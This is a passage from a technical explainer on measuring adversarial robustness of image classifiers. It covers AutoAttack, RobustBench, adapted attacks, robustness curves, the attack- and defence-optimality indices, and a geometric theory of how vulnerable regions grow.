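A fixed budget avoids problems with the average distance. When an attack fails on an image, the average has no distance to include, which is how the 112-pixel limit distorted the estimates for defensive distillation. At a fixed budget, that image counts as correct, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also uses the true labels, which ρ does not. The adversarial training that Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 fits a network to a chosen budget, which makes that budget the obvious one to test.

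Some researchers still lead with an average distance, and the figure can be badly wrong. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies networks that score a photograph of a bird on 312 attributes, such as a curved beak, and then predict the species from those scores. Sridhar reports that a new training method raised the smallest change to the scores that alters the prediction from 0.46 to over 4,200, while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. But each score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart in L2. If the classifier still predicts more than one species, every list is within 17.7 of one with a different label, so 4,200 can't be a true minimum perturbation.

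### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Results at the same budget are hard to compare if every researcher uses a different attack. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a standard one, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to choose:

- Two are versions of auto-projected gradient descent (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One follows the gradient of the usual training loss. The other divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying every logit by 100 has no effect on it.
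- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, using linear approximations as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

The attacks run in sequence, each on only the images that the network still labels correctly. In an example from the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, a defended network labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct, or 58%. The first version of APGD fools the network on 19 of the 46, leaving 27, and the second fools it on one more, leaving 26, or 52%.

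Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, they note that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than almost all of the evaluations in the original publications. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% for TRADES, but the leaderboard gives 53.08%. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

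A fixed attack can't suit every defence, so RobustBench accepts only defences that have generally nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated. Developers could still tune a defence specifically to withstand AutoAttack, so RobustBench also accepts attacks that researchers adapt to one defence, and it records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

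Adapted attacks changed the assessment of MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network so that small deviations of its internal features from their averages have no effect. This makes the gradient zero wherever those deviations occur, so the adapted attack computes gradients through a smooth approximation, the method that defeated thermometer encoding. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 from the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

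| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases AutoAttack shows a gain, while the adapted attack puts the modified network slightly below the original.

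### The best scores in late 2026

The first of these networks, from 2024, leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher score for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They tested it only with AutoAttack, so an attack adapted to their network might lower the score.

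| CIFAR-10 network, L∞ budget of about 8/255 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Leaderboard's first place (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Much of the progress comes from training on generated images. The leaderboard's first network used 300 million of them. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller transformer, using 40-step PGD as the attack. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it reached 77.16% accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy. When generated images made up 90% of the training data, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. This joint improvement supports the view that a shortage of data causes much of the apparent conflict between accuracy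 and robustness. Transformers need more data than most networks, so the gain may be smaller for other designs.

Defended networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended networks on RobustBench, none newer than 2024, with ordinary ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is 99.5% accurate, and the ten most robust networks at 8/255 are 5.85 points less accurate on average. For ImageNet, where the usual L∞ budget is 4/255, Bunzel could match all 30 defended networks to ordinary ones of the same design, and the defended networks were 8.52 points less accurate on average. The most robust of them had a robust accuracy of 62.12% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, because it uses MeanSparse and Bunzel relies on AutoAttack's figures.

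### The area under the curve

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, so robust accuracy at one budget is a single point on it. The average distance is the area under the curve if inputs the classifier already mislabels count as distance zero.

Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest error, and let acc(ε) be robust accuracy at ε, the share of inputs with d(x) above ε.

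An input at distance 0.4 counts as correct at every budget from 0 up to 0.4 and at none beyond. Its own curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.4, so its area is 0.4. The classifier's curve is the average of these individual curves, which gives

mean of d(x) = ∫ acc(ε) dε, for ε from 0 to ∞

In the earlier example of five images, the distances were 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.154. The curve is at 80% until ε = 0.05, 60% until 0.12, 40% until 0.2 and 20% until 0.4. The area under it is 0.04 + 0.042 + 0.032 + 0.04 = 0.154, which equals the mean.

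The curve shows both parts of the definition of robustness. It starts at ordinary accuracy, because only mislabelled inputs have a distance of zero, and the slower it falls, the more consistent the classifier is around the inputs it gets right. The area under the curve combines the two into one number, so a classifier that labels half of its inputs correctly, each at distance 2 from an error, has the same area as one that labels all of them correctly, each at distance 1.

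The average can also mislead when two classifiers are equally accurate. Suppose that classifiers A and B both label five inputs correctly. A has a distance of 0.5 on each. B has a distance of 0.1 on four of them and 2.6 on the fifth. B has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5, but its robust accuracy is often lower:

| Budget ε | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
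| 3 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.3, an attacker can fool B on four of the five inputs and A on none. B's higher mean comes entirely from one input. Increasing that input's distance from 2.6 to 5.1 would raise the mean to 1.1 without changing B's robust accuracy at any budget below 2.6. The median distance, where the robustness curve drops below 50%, is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. At ε = 1, B looks more robust because it still gets one input right, but this result doesn't show that A is far better against smaller changes. The two curves cross at ε = 0.5, so neither classifier is more robust at every budget.

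### Measuring the whole curve

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so drawing a curve with it takes many runs. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool or the attacks of Carlini and Wagner, returns the distance to the adversarial example it finds for each image. One run estimates the whole curve, because an image with an adversarial example at distance 0.2 also fails at every larger budget. The estimated curve can be too high but not too low, because each distance is an upper bound on the smallest distance that causes an error.

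Scionis and colleagues combine minimum-norm attacks to bring the estimate as low as possible. For each image they keep the smallest distance that any attack in a pool has found. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. An earlier benchmark, AttackBench, introduced a score for how close a single attack comes to this frontier, called the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (rectangle − area under the attack's curve) / (rectangle − area under the frontier)

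The rectangle's height is the ordinary accuracy, and its width is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose a network labels three images correctly. One attack finds distances of 1, 3 and 4, and another finds 2, 2 and 4, so the frontier is 1, 2 and 4. The frontier's area is 7/3, each attack's area is 8/3, and the rectangle's is 4. Each attack scores (4 − 8/3) / (4 − 7/3), or 80%, and the two together score 100%.

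Scionis and colleagues started with seven attacks and added random restarts and searches aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. One of the seven is new and turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack. It starts from the distance that the linear formula predicts, then lowers the limit on perturbation size after a success and raises it after a failure.

Running the full pool takes a lot of compute, so they chose a subset with a greedy procedure. It repeatedly gives more queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network, to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They built these ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network. The table shows the number of test networks on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. In the last column,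 a negative number means the ensemble found lower robust accuracy, and so was the stronger attack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard budget, 12,000 queries | Mean difference at standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | −1.5 points |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | +0.2 points |

The advantage is clearest in L2. One ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 3, but only 15.5% under the largest ensemble. In L∞, the norm that researchers test most, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the standard budget. It also used fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image on these networks.

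The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Most differences in AOI in L∞ are only a few tenths of a percentage point, so this error could affect the comparison.

### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

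To compare defences, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any network in a collection achieves on each image. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. A network's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI(f) = area under f's curve / area under the defence frontier

Because each area is an average distance, the DOI is the network's average distance divided by the frontier's. The frontier is the same for every network in the collection, so the DOI ranks them as their average distances would. The DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it has the same weakness as the average. For classifiers A and B, the frontier distances are 0.5 on four inputs and 2.6 on the fifth, with a mean of 0.92. A's DOI is 0.5/0.92, or 54%, and B's is 65%, so B ranks first even though four of its five inputs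 are fragile. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small or large changes, and advise considering which part of the curve matters for the intended use.

Something similar happened with two real CIFAR-10 networks in L2. At the standard budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and the Maini network's DOI is slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

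Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. In L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the ranking follows ordinary accuracy. In L∞, they found that only one pair of defences changed order beyond the standard budget, so most of the reordering in that norm probably happens at smaller budgets.

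The DOI removes the choice of budget but still depends on the norm. Here are four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with their ranks in brackets:

| Network | Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | L∞ | 36.0% (13) | 25.5% (14) | 54.2% (16) | 87.7% (1) |
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 63.4% (3) | 81.9% (1) | 73.9% (3) | 43.3% (16) |
| Zhong and colleagues | L0 | 72.2% (1) | 17.3% (18) | 19.9% (18) | 13.5% (18) |
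| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 64.6% (2) | 60.0% (3) | 60.4% (7) | 45.6% (15) |

The best network in L∞ ranks in the bottom half in every other norm. Even training against three norms at once didn't produce a high rank in all of them.

The index also depends on the pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients, and warn that their results aren't reliable for defences that mask gradients. A strong attack can also miss adversarial examples that a weaker one finds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which still reports robust accuracy at fixed budgets, compared a new L0 attack with the L0 version of AutoAttack. Across 13 CIFAR-10 test settings, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the older one failed, but failed in 263 where the older one succeeded.

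More queries can only lower a network's estimated curve, so Scionis and colleagues reject a new defence without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000. The rejection holds for their ensemble, but a better attack might lower the established defence's curve enough to reverse the order.

The choice of networks in the collection affects the classifiers' scores but not their ranking. If we add a third classifier with a distance of 1 on all five inputs, the frontier's mean rises from 0.92 to 1.32. A's DOI then falls from 54% to 38% and B's from 65% to 45%, although neither classifier has changed. Scionis and colleagues therefore published a fixed reference collection for scoring new defences.

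### How vulnerable regions grow

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues that distances, margins and robust accuracies each record "only one projection" of a classifier's weaknesses, and that none of them alone shows how vulnerable regions form and spread as the perturbation budget ε increases. Huang studies the vulnerable mass, the probability that an input lies within ε of the decision boundary. For a classifier that labels every input correctly, this is 1 minus robust accuracy.

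Suppose that the budget rises from ε to ε + t, where t is small. Under certain regularity conditions, the vulnerable mass that one region gains is proportional to t^γ, up to constant factors, with

γ = (m − k) / β

Here m is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, and k is the number of directions along this surface in which an input can move without at first changing its distance to the boundary. The exponent β describes how that distance rises in the remaining directions, and β = 1 means it rises steadily.

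Suppose data are spread over a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. If the decision boundary crosses the sheet in a straight line, raising the budget by t adds a strip whose width is proportional to t. Here m = 2, k = 1 and β = 1, so γ = 1. Suppose instead that a tiny pocket of wrong labels lies at height ε above the sheet, and that distance is measured in L1. An input that is u and v away from the point below the pocket, along the sheet's two axes, is at distance ε + |u| + |v| from the pocket. No budget below ε reaches the pocket from the sheet. A budget of ε + t reaches it from a diamond of area 2t², so k = 0 and γ = 2.

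If a classifier has both kinds of weakness, how quickly it loses robust accuracy depends on the size of each. Its robust accuracy at ε doesn't show how quickly either weakness reduces it, and a test just below ε doesn't detect the pocket. The full curve shows the combined loss but not which inputs or regions cause it.

Huang also distinguishes whether a nearby error exists from whether an attack can reach it, which is the same distinction as between Δ(x) and the distance an attack finds. The theory is structural and gives no algorithm, so applying it to a trained network would first require a way to find these regions and measure their exponents.
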